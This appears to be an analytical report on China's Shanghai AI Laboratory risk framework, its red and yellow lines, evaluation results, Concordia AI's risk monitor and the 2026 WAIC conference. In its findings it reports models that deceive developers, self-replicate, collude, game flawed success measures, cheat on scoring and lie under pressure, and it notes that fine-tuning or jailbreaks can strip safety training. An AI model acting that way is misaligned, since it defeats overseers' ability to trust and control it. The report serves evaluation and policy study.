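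| Uncontrolled AI research | Loss of control | Appearing to pursue the developers' goal while secretly pursuing another |
| Self-replication | Loss of control | An agent setting up a working copy of itself on other machines without supervision |
| Collusion | Systemic | Several agents cooperating to defraud people |

The Framework's list leaves out accidents. It also leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, although Yu Xiaohui of CAICT warned about both types of weapon at the safety plenary on the day Zhou presented the Framework. The area called uncontrolled AI research is also narrower than its name suggests. The tests look for hidden goals in a model that works on AI, whereas Zheng Nanning warned that day about AI that improves itself faster than people can follow. A system could do that while openly pursuing the goal its developers gave it.

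### How the lines are set

In the Framework, a red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could contribute to it. Developers can't directly test for an outcome they are trying to prevent, so in practice most of the work goes into the yellow lines.

The tester builds a scenario by combining three things, which give the method its name, E-T-C analysis. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines all three. Concordia AI wrote this companion to the Framework with the Chinese developer Z.AI, and it covers models that anyone can download.

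- The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which people use the model, including the field, the users, the rules that apply and the oversight available.
- The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. It may be a criminal, a careless operator, biased training data or the model's own misaligned behaviour.
- The enabling capability (C) is what the model can do, without extra safeguards, that makes the scenario possible. Testers concentrate on "bottleneck" capabilities, whose presence or absence most directly decides whether the harm can happen.

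A hypothetical case of biological misuse illustrates the Framework's method. The red line might be an attack with a dangerous pathogen that the attackers could not have carried out without AI. The tester works backwards from that outcome to a scenario. The threat source might be a small, malicious group with little laboratory experience, and the deployment environment a public chatbot that anyone can use under a false name. Even with textbooks, the group would lack the practical skill of working out why an experiment has failed, which scientists usually learn from experienced colleagues. Troubleshooting is therefore a likely bottleneck, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests it separately from knowledge of hazards.

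A model reaches the yellow line when its help would make this scenario realistic. The developer then has to strengthen the safeguards, for instance by training the model to refuse such requests, screening inputs and outputs, and checking the identity of customers who need advanced help with biology. The developer then tests the model again and can release it under those controls if the remaining risk is tolerable. If the model would still make the red-line outcome possible for the group, the developer has to suspend work on it or keep it off the market.

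Changing any of the three parts can change the verdict. The same troubleshooting skill might be acceptable in a model that only supervised hospital staff can use. Tse and colleagues add another dimension, societal resilience (R), which is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their scheme, a model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. If companies that make custom DNA check every order for dangerous sequences, the group in the example will have trouble even with an excellent tutor.

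Counting outside defences is sensible, but it means that the same model could be acceptable in one country and unacceptable in another. A developer can restrict a hosted service to certain countries but can't do that with a model that anyone can download. For downloadable models, the cautious choice would be to set the threshold for the least prepared society that the model is likely to reach, though Tse and colleagues don't propose this.

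The framework recommends a "holistic judgment" rather than a separate test for each dimension, so such a threshold is not numerical, and two careful panels could disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In 2025 the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

### What each zone obliges a developer to do

Developers are supposed to analyse a model before they build it, again before release, and continuously afterwards. They then place the model in one of three zones.

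| Zone | Framework, as the laboratory applied it in 2025 | Companion for open-weight models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Release the weights in full, with documentation and monitoring through the available feedback channels |
| Yellow | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment | Restrict or stage the release, for example by admitting vetted researchers first |
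| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately mitigated | Suspend or postpone the release; if the weights are already out, hosting sites and others have to respond |

In the red zone, the choice between suspending development and suspending deployment matters a great deal. Suspending deployment works well against misuse, because customers never get the model. It does much less about a model that deceives its developers or copies itself, which could happen before deployment, during training or testing. For the loss-of-control areas, a developer would have to suspend development too, and the Framework would be stronger if it stated this.

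The Framework's governance advice focuses on structures within the developer's own organisation, such as risk committees, review boards and internal lines of accountability. A separate proposal with a similar name, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), recommends making one named person the "risk owner" for each risk and having the board oversee senior managers' decisions about risk. Either arrangement can make it harder for a company to ignore bad test results, but neither involves anyone independent of the company.

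### Later versions and the problem of open weights

The laboratory revised its tests before it revised the Framework. In February 2026 it published a new edition of the test report, which it calls F1.5. The new edition is also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) and still relies on version 1.0 of the Framework. Among other changes, it adds 17 difficult cyberattack scenarios and a set-up that pits attack against defence to find and repair weaknesses automatically. AI45Lab has also published two software testing tools, one for scoring a model's safety and another for diagnosing its faults.

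The laboratory and Concordia AI followed with Framework 2.0 in July 2026. It has the same six stages and sets specific red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion, and loss of control. Tse and colleagues published their companion later in the year. Concordia AI co-wrote both documents, so its account of what 2.0 contains should be accurate, but it is not a neutral judge of the framework's quality.

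The companion addresses a serious weakness in 2.0. According to Tse and colleagues, the measures that 2.0 recommends for the yellow zone are identity checks on users, limits on what goes in and out of the developer's service, and oversight of where and how people use the model. These measures work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers or controls access to it. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models and give up that control at release, so without the companion, much of the yellow-zone advice would have been useless to them.

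Safety training remains in the weights after release, but it doesn't last well. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and that even harmless training data can weaken it by accident. Methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by what a skilled and well-funded team could get out of it, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. A single expert team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

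The most durable protection they describe is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that the model never had. But a user can still supply the missing information while the model is running, for example by connecting it to a search tool.

Tse and colleagues also assess each release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available, a concept Chris Meserole discussed at WAIC in 2024. An open model that exceeds the best closed ones calls for the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light measures. They acknowledge that this approach can miss small increases that add up. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5 percent over the one before, the total would rise by about 63 percent, although every release would look acceptable on its own. They therefore ask developers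 to review the cumulative trend periodically.

The companion omits loss of control from its list of risks that open release makes worse, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release worsens it. They promise to add it if the evidence changes. The omission is hard to justify. If a model tended to resist oversight, publishing its weights would put copies in the hands of thousands of operators, many of them with no monitoring, and nobody could shut them all down. The evidence may be missing because such models don't exist yet, but a release can't be reversed, so waiting for evidence is riskier than it would be for a hosted model.

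### The other SafeWork projects

The Framework, code-named SafeWork-F1, is part of a larger programme that Zhou announced at WAIC in 2025. SafeWork-V1 explores using formal verification to prove mathematically that code written by AI agents meets its specification. Such a proof covers the code but not the agent, and it is only as good as the specification. SafeWork-T1 is a platform for training safe reasoning models faster, including models that handle images as well as text. SafeWork-R1 is one such model. The laboratory trained it with an emphasis on safety, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and claims that it developed "intrinsic safety reasoning and self-reflection abilities". These abilities are close to the reflectable layer of the causal ladder, so R1 is probably the nearest thing to a test of the laboratory's main technical idea. Concordia AI regards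 the whole programme as an attempt to put the 45-degree law into practice.

### Comparison with Western developers' frameworks

Western companies wrote similar documents before the laboratory did. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) traces the spread of such policies to the Seoul summit of May 2024. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve developers had published one by December 2025, and these documents usually include methods for identifying and assessing risks, thresholds, mitigations, commitments to pause, and governance arrangements.

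Much of the Framework would therefore be familiar to anyone who had read those policies. OpenAI expects strong safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development for those with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests to identify models before they reach a critical level. These resemble the yellow line. The risks overlap too, with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research on almost every list. The policies differ more on persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from the risks it tracks in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September. The Western policies rarely include fraud by groups of AI agents working together.

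The Framework differs from Western companies' policies mainly in whom it binds. A Western company's policy describes what that company will do with its own models, and outsiders can hold the company to it. The Framework is advice from a laboratory and a safety organisation to developers in general, and publishing it did not commit any Chinese company to anything. It isn't clear that it binds even the laboratory, which builds its own models, called InternLM. The 18 models the laboratory tested in 2025 came from seven other developers.

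The Western policies also leave most of the checking to the developer, but they come with more outside pressure. METR (2025), an American non-profit that tests AI models, published a sample framework for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has sections on independent external assessors, reports about each model and who is responsible for which risk. The companion to the Chinese Framework likewise recommends giving outside auditors full access to a model's weights, at least for the most capable open releases. Neither document requires any particular developer to give auditors access.

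If a developer ignores its own red line, the consequences depend on where it operates. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation for not following it. That is a small sum for these companies, so the law probably works mainly by making their promises public and checkable. The EU's AI Act also imposes documentation and transparency duties. The Framework has no such legal backing. A model in its red zone "necessitates" suspension, but the developer decides which zone the model is in, does not have to report to anyone if it continues, and faces no penalty.

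Western companies can also rewrite their own policies, and a company under commercial pressure may loosen a threshold as a model approaches it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory faces less of that pressure when it judges other developers' models. A company's policy normally covers only its own models, but the laboratory could apply one set of lines to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek and publish the results side by side.

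## What did tests based on such thresholds find?

The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first test results with the Framework in July 2025, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. None of the 18 models it tested had crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most were there for biological and chemical risks too. These results cover an earlier generation of AI, models available by 10 July 2025. The laboratory tested 13 newer models for a February 2026 edition. Concordia AI runs a separate Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform and launched a new version of it at WAIC in July 2026.

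### The July 2025 results

Thirteen of the 18 models had open weights: six from Alibaba, four from Meta, two from DeepSeek and one from Mistral. The other five were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and o4-mini. By then Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also offered stronger models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.

The testers first scored each model's general ability, to compare its risk with its capability. On each test they gave the weakest model 0 and the strongest 1, and scaled the rest in proportion. On a set of competition maths problems, for example, the lowest score was 6.7 percent and the highest 86.7 percent, so GPT-4o's 20 percent became about 0.17. They then averaged the scaled scores. Where a risk area had its own specialist tests, such as exams on computer security, those made up half of the total.

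This kind of score only compares a model with the others in the pool. If the laboratory had added a model that solved every problem, GPT-4o's score would have fallen from 0.17 to 0.14.

The testers ran two experiments on cyber offence. The first used 40 professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles from a public set called CyBench, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. The results give some idea of how much the model could help a moderately skilled attacker. The second tested whether a model could carry out an attack by itself, from finding a weakness to exploiting it.

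| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | What changed in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green | 17 harder scenarios |
| Biological and chemical | Testers could not rule out yellow for most models | Not retested |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Newer models, persuading other models |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New test of what flawed training data does |
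| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green | New tests of agents that change as they work |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New scenario in which the agent is under threat of termination |
| Collusion | No zone assigned | Not retested |

The mostly green ratings are less reassuring because some of the models tested were weak. Half of the 18 correctly answered fewer than a fifth of the questions in GAIA, a test of assistant tasks such as web research, even though the testers counted a question as correct if any of five attempts succeeded. A model that struggles with those tasks is unlikely to set up a working copy of itself on another computer, so its green rating for self-replication is weak evidence about stronger models.

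The yellow ratings for deception and self-replication all went to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Only eight of the 18 models tested were of this kind. Developers have since made reasoning standard in their leading models, so the minority rated yellow was probably a better guide to later models than the majority rated green.

Most models reached the yellow zone for persuasion, perhaps because persuasion doesn't require a model to use tools or plan a long task. The testers based that rating on how effectively the models influenced people. They were more cautious about biology and chemistry, where they wanted detailed work on who might misuse a model, and how, before drawing stronger conclusions.

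Newer models also had gradually lower safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, whereas under the 45-degree law safety should have risen with capability. A model can be in the green zone even as scores fall from one generation to the next, and that trend is arguably more useful to a developer deciding what to work on.

### The February 2026 edition

The laboratory's next round of testing ended on 31 January 2026. It covered 13 models, none of them from the previous round, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, GLM-4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Eight came from six Chinese companies, but DeepSeek was not one of them. The introduction to the list of models still mentions Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral, apparently because the text was left over from the year before.

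*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* cites METR's estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months as one reason for testing again. The laboratory did not repeat its biological and chemical tests, though its earlier results there had been the least conclusive. The 2026 abstract and overview table also describe the risks without sorting models into zones. Because the two editions have no model in common, a reader can't easily tell whether the frontier has moved closer to any particular line.

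In cyber offence, the laboratory expanded its simulated attacks to 32 environments. In the capture-the-flag puzzles, models that were better at general reasoning were also better at hacking. They solved easy and medium puzzles quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or taking apart complicated software. They rarely recovered from an error, so they tended to succeed on the first try or not at all.

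The testers reported that recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. They had models try to change the opinions of other models, which is cheaper than recruiting volunteers and avoids manipulating real people. However, a model may change its stated opinion more readily than a person would, so this result does not directly update the 2025 finding about influence on humans. The laboratory also trained models to resist persuasion, which cut the shift in opinion by up to 62 percent without making the models less capable. This training protects an AI system from manipulation by another, for example when two agents negotiate, but it does not protect people from persuasive chatbots.

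Researchers had already found that a model trained on bad examples in one field can become dishonest in others, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The laboratory's most worrying result was that flaws in 1 to 5 percent of the examples were enough to cause this, which could mean only 100 bad examples in a set of 10,000. Removing flawed examples brought small but measurable gains in honesty. A developer who collects training data from users or other models would have trouble keeping the share of flawed examples that low.

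The new tests of AI research looked at agents that store memories of past work and build their own tools. These agents can pick up bad habits without anyone training them. A customer service agent might notice that refunds earn high ratings and start refunding everyone. The testers found that agents exploited flawed measures of success and reused unsafe tools at "non-negligible levels", and that reminders to be safe gave only superficial protection. They also watched OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and concluded that using it may not make agents less safe.

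In the 2026 edition, the laboratory labelled each model "standard" or "reasoning" to find out whether reasoning ability goes along with particular risks. It put Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro in the standard group, although both are reasoning models, so any comparison of the two groups' averages would understate the difference.

The project page of AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety centre, still listed the February edition as the latest in June 2026.

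### How Concordia AI's risk monitor works

The laboratory publishes reports only occasionally, while Concordia AI set up its monitoring platform to follow the same kinds of risk continuously. The platform's first report covered the third quarter of 2025. According to Concordia AI's summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the platform covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

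For each area, a model gets a capability score and a safety score from public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The capability benchmarks measure dangerous skills, such as exploiting software flaws, and the safety benchmarks measure things like how often a model refuses a harmful request. Concordia AI then reports a risk index, which is evidently higher for a model that is capable and poorly safeguarded. The summary does not give the formula for the index. If the formula gave refusals a lot of weight, a very capable model could still score as low risk.

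The headline figure for each area is the highest index any model has reached so far. Over the year to the first report, it rose by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. Because the figure can't fall, it would not reflect the improvement by DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, which brought down their indices in the three misuse areas after early spikes. One careless release could also raise it even if every other developer became more careful. The figure is a reasonable measure of the worst model available, which is what matters if an attacker can choose freely, but a poor measure of the industry's behaviour.

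OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in every area. Indices rose sharply for xAI's Grok on loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan on biological risks. Reasoning models were far more capable than others but about equally safe. Open and closed models were broadly similar, except that open ones had notably lower biological scores.

The best score on CyBench, the set of puzzles that the laboratory also used, rose from 25 to 40 percent in a year. The best score on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7. In biology, four models, including o4-mini, beat human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The strongest version of GPT-5 scored 71.5 on questions about DNA and protein sequences, while the experts scored 79.

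Safeguards had not kept up. Only 40 percent of the models refused more than 80 percent of the harmful questions in one biology benchmark, and only 15 percent did in another. In a chemistry benchmark, 30 percent did. Refusal rates had barely improved over the year. Concordia AI also tried 31 ways of getting around safety training, and only the Claude and GPT families kept scoring above 80 out of 100.

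Concordia AI used honesty as an early warning for loss of control, since a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. It used the MASK benchmark, which establishes what a model believes through neutral questions and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief when pressured to lie. Four models scored above 80, and 30 percent of the models scored below 50. Lying under pressure is worth measuring, but it is quite different from escaping human control, since an honest model could still openly resist being switched off.

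### What the monitor reported in 2026

In May 2026 Concordia AI published its report on the first quarter, "Frontier AI Risk Trends Are Splitting Apart". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control was stagnating.

Developers know how to teach a model to refuse, and a refusal is easy to check. They also have a commercial reason to teach it, because a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon would cause a scandal. Honesty and willingness to accept oversight are harder to train, since a model may learn to look honest only when someone is checking. The laboratory's experiments from three months earlier fit this explanation, since cleaner data improved honesty only slightly and safety reminders changed agents' behaviour only superficially. The two sources are not fully independent, because Concordia AI disclosed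 in 2025 that its technical staff had contributed to the laboratory's first report.

A separate assessment reached a similar conclusion two months later. The Future of Life Institute, the American advocacy group co-founded by Max Tegmark, had seven outside reviewers grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that existential safety was the weakest category across the industry. The reviewers gave companies credit for monitoring models' reasoning and for planning against loss of control, but thought these measures would not be enough for a sufficiently capable system. They graded companies' plans, whereas Concordia AI tested models, so their agreement gives the conclusion some support. But the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and Tegmark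 and Brian Tse of Concordia AI both signed the Shanghai Consensus.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July 2026. According to the headline of its update the following month, risk indices "rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". The headline leaves out the scores, the model names and whether the threshold was a yellow line or a red one.

A severalfold rise would be a sharp acceleration. At 50 percent a year, the fastest growth in the first report, an index takes about 2.7 years to triple, and at 17 percent it takes seven. A steep rise is plausible because models became much more capable between the two reports, particularly at hacking. But a new version of a monitor often comes with harder benchmarks or a new formula, and either can multiply an index even if the models haven't changed. To separate the two effects, Concordia AI would have to score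 the older models with the new method and show both series. Until then, the number of models past a threshold is a sounder measure than the rise in the index, provided the threshold has not moved.

### Do the tests understate what models can do?

A model that fails a test of dangerous capability might have passed with better tools, more attempts or clearer instructions, so the failure is hard to interpret. Testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and some of the laboratory's own figures suggest that it did not always manage this.

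Alibaba's QwQ-32b solved 70 percent of the competition mathematics problems in the 2025 report, and Mistral's small model solved 10 percent. Both scored 8.5 percent on GAIA, which requires models to use tools. QwQ may have been bad with tools, or the standard agent software, which allowed 75 messages per task, may not have suited it. Another Alibaba model, Qwen-3-32b, scored 33.9 percent on GAIA with its reasoning mode off and 26.1 percent with it on, which fits the second explanation. The laboratory's table of general ability also lists Claude Sonnet 4 only with its reasoning mode off.

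The number of attempts matters even more. A model that solves a puzzle one time in four will solve it at least once in ten tries about 94 percent of the time, and a real attacker can usually try again. In September 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about three-quarters of the CyBench puzzles with ten tries at each. Concordia AI's first report, which also covered Sonnet 4.5, gave 40 percent as the best score of any model on the same benchmark. Both figures may be accurate, but a model appears much closer to a threshold when judged by the higher one.

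Public benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability. Developers train models on much of the internet, which includes published test questions and sometimes the answers, so a model may have memorised part of a test. A high score on a quiz about hazardous knowledge is therefore weaker evidence of ability than success at a new task.

### Where the results differ from British and American ones

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more worrying results on cyber offence than the Shanghai AI Laboratory. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models managed only apprentice-level tasks in 2023 but began in 2025 to complete expert-level ones, which typically require more than ten years' experience. The Shanghai laboratory placed all 18 models it tested in the green zone in 2025, and the 2026 edition of its report still described a ceiling on harder puzzles.

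The results differ partly because AISI and the laboratory report different things. AISI plots the best result any model has achieved so far, whereas the laboratory asked whether particular models, several of them not the strongest available, made a threat scenario realistic. A model could finish one expert task and still be unable to carry out a whole attack. But a yellow line is meant to give early warning, and if models were completing expert-level work while every rating stayed green, the line was probably too high or the tests too weak.

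The results on biology agree much more closely. AISI found that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, Concordia AI found much the same for written protocols, and the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out a similar danger. Given this agreement, it is hard to understand why the laboratory decided not to retest biology in 2026.

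American testing also supports Concordia AI's low risk ratings for Claude. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on the center's risk index and called the model the safest frontier model at the time.

### Who sets the thresholds, and who checks the testers

The laboratory wrote the Framework with Concordia AI, chose the tests, decided what results would count as crossing a line, and then reported that no model had crossed a red line. It called these boundaries "preliminary", which is fair, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds no stable scientific consensus in the field. The choice of test can decide whether a model passes. In Concordia AI's two biology benchmarks, 40 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of harmful questions on one, and 15 percent did so on the other. A regulator that required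 that refusal rate would fail 60 or 85 percent of the models, depending on the benchmark.

Refusals are also a doubtful basis for scoring open models because, as Tse and colleagues pointed out, users can train the refusals away.

Neither edition includes a model from the laboratory's own InternLM series, so the laboratory has shown how rivals' models compare with its thresholds but not how its own do. Adding InternLM would have taken little extra work, and an outside body could have run those tests to avoid a conflict of interest.

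Concordia AI does not build models and describes itself as an independent social enterprise. But it wrote the companion framework with three employees of Z.AI, which makes the GLM models that any monitor of Chinese AI has to cover. It also needs good relations with Chinese institutions to hold its forums. Its published results don't seem to favour Chinese companies, since it ranked two American model families as the safest and criticised Hunyuan by name. That is decent evidence against national bias, but it doesn't rule out smaller favours, such as gentler wording about a partner.

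Western tests have similar problems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that companies' own evaluations cover a narrow range of risks and have weak validity, and that external reviews are "far from independent".

One way to reduce these conflicts is to publish rules about them. Gray Swan (2026), an American company that tests models for AI developers and governments, opened a public tracker of 17 safety benchmarks in December 2026. It says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control, publishes a policy on conflicts of interest and lets anyone reuse the data. It still earns money from the developers it ranks, and it built 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, which sells chips to those developers and releases its own models. In the tracker's first results, models from Anthropic and OpenAI cheated least often on tasks with flawed scoring, at rates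 between 0.7 and 9.5 percent.

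## What happened at the 2026 conference?

President Xi Jinping opened WAIC on 17 July 2026 with his first keynote at the conference, in which he spoke more directly about the dangers of AI than he had before in public. By the time Concordia AI launched its new risk monitor there on 19 July, 29 countries had just founded WAICO, and heads of government had taken most of the attention. Researchers and officials held safety sessions much like those of earlier years, but talked more about AI agents and attacks on critical infrastructure.

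### Xi Jinping on loss of control

Xi had previously given his fullest remarks on AI at Politburo study sessions, which are closed to the public and reported only in official summaries. At WAIC he spoke publicly and used the term 失控 (*shikong*), "loss of control", about AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, commented on the speech in DigiChina's *Forum* and knew of no earlier time he had applied the term specifically to AI. In January he had given a similar warning at a study session, but about future technologies in general.

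He also spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险) and called for an early warning system, new laws and regulations, technical systems for monitoring risk, and emergency response. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noted in the same collection that he gave these remarks a prominent place. Chinese leaders have usually left AI safety to the end of a speech or listed it with other governance topics.

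In the phrase "inherent and secondary", "inherent" translates 内生, literally "arising from within", and "secondary" translates 衍生, "derived". An inherent risk would therefore be a fault in the AI system itself, and a secondary risk would follow from how people use it. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays mostly by attendees, translates the pair as "internal" and "external". One contributor, Kristy Loke, sees an overlap with the Western distinction between misaligned AI and misuse of AI.

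Her reading is plausible, but a system that leaks data or produces forbidden text also has an inherent fault, so the phrase alone doesn't show that Xi was thinking of AI that deceives its developers. Analysts disagree about how much he had that in mind.

"Early warning" is also ambiguous. In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Framework it means a threshold that a particular model reaches, but governments also use the term for systems that monitor for floods or epidemics. In the same speech, Xi offered 30 countries a Chinese early-warning system for weather, called Mazu. His words could describe a national network that collects reports of AI incidents as well as they describe yellow lines.

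### Open source in the same speech

Xi presented open-source AI as a matter of fairness between countries. According to Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026), he warned that unequal access to AI was creating "new historical injustices" and urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open models. South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping calls for ‘openness’, opposes ‘one country’ rule in AI* (2026) reports that he also opposed the domination of AI by "one country". He presumably meant the United States.

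Before Xi's speech, speculation had been growing that safety concerns would lead Chinese regulators to stop companies from releasing open models. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) took Xi to mean that China would not abandon open models, although regulation was becoming a higher priority.

Open release and human control are difficult to combine, because nobody can recall published weights. A regulator can still require tests before release, which would be the obvious way to pursue both of Xi's aims. Caixin Global (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, both praised Chinese open models as valuable for the world and called for mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability.

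### The Chair's Statement

The official outcome document, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), covers AI risk in four of its 15 points. The hosts called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". They wanted AI agents' decision-making authority to be clearly defined and their actions recorded. They also asked for crisis management arrangements "on a global scale" to deal with terrorists and criminal groups that misuse AI.

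The most pointed passage describes frontier models as a potential threat to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. The hosts said the world's leading AI companies should "advance R&D with prudence", build guardrails into their models and deploy them safely. The companies best known for such models were American, so the hosts gave up little by making this request, but it applies equally to Chinese developers.

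The hosts distinguished an agent's "endogenous security capacity" from risks "derived from" its use. Xi's speech used almost the same two categories, which supports the literal reading of his phrase.

The statement sets no red lines or deadlines, lists no tests, and doesn't name biological or nuclear weapons. In these respects it is much vaguer than the statements scientists had signed at the IDAIS meetings. It also commits the delegations to very little. A host country usually issues a chair's statement when it doesn't need, or can't get, every delegation's agreement to a text.

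Around the time of the conference, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued an initiative on governing AI agents internationally, which includes a section on respecting different countries' models of governance. China's National Development and Reform Commission also issued an action plan for cooperation on AI development.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation, separate from the UN and based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at WAIC 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Caixin Global and Graylin and colleagues together name 12 of the other founders: Belarus, Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela. No major Western democracy signed, though membership is open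 to all countries. WAICO's stated aim is to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries by helping the Global South develop, use and govern the technology.

Xi announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. He also promised centres for applying AI, run jointly with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia.

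None of these commitments concerns severe risks, and the founding governments may not have wanted them to. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Graylin and colleagues report that most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building their own AI capacity. WAICO could still start working on safety testing later, particularly if its members want to check the open models they are adopting.

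### Concordia AI's forum

Concordia AI had held a safety forum at WAIC in 2024 and 2025. It called the 2026 event the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, using "agentic" in the name for the first time. Brian Tse, its chief executive, told Sixth Tone (*At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up*) that he had heard more discussion in China about cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure. He said many experts at the conference's forums worried that misuse was "developing faster than society's current defenses".

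Concordia AI published its takeaways from the forum on 11 August. It highlighted five speakers:

- Yoshua Bengio
- Alondra Nelson, an American sociologist who ran the White House science office for part of 2022
- Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- Xue Lan of Tsinghua
- Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies

The headline lists open weights, recursive self-improvement and global AI governance as the subjects, but doesn't show who spoke on which subject or who disagreed with whom. Several of the five had recently taken positions related to these subjects, and some of those positions are in tension.

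Bengio had helped write the London statement in April, in which IDAIS scientists suggested keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data of open models. Zhou directs a laboratory that releases open models. The two positions are compatible if developers filter their data. But filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because attackers need largely the same knowledge as good programmers and defenders, and removing it would make the model less useful. Cyberattacks are therefore probably the harder case for anyone who wants to keep models open.

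Zheng Nanning warned about recursive self-improvement in 2025, and one of the IDAIS scientists' Beijing red lines forbids it without human approval. In a presentation at WAIC 2026, which Paul Triolo describes in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, Zhou advocated a single process for testing a model's abilities, safety, behaviour as an agent and use of tools throughout the model's life.

Continuous testing suits a changing system better than one examination before release, but it works only if the testers can keep up. A system that redesigned itself every week might have changed again before they finished. Requiring human approval for each change would give them time but would slow development. Approval alone offers little protection if the people approving a change can't tell what it does.

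Gill works for the UN, but WAICO is not part of it. In the Chair's Statement, the hosts tried to reconcile WAICO with the UN by declaring support for the UN's dialogue and its scientific panel. According to Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, he had co-chaired the panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July, with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

Bengio also addressed the conference remotely on 17 July, the day of Xi's speech. CAI Global's *Canada’s First WAIC 2026 Global AI Insights Dialogue* (2026), a press release from a Canadian-Asian business council, lists him among three Canadian Turing Award winners who contributed to the conference. The others were Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Gilles Brassard, a founder of quantum cryptography.

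### The Tsinghua forum

Tsinghua's I-AIIG held its fourth annual WAIC forum on 18 July. More than 300 people attended, and the institute counted over 150,000 online views, its highest total yet. The theme was how to move from agreed principles to action. Xue Lan argued that AI is advancing faster than the world can govern it, and that the main question is now how to govern it in practice rather than whether to.

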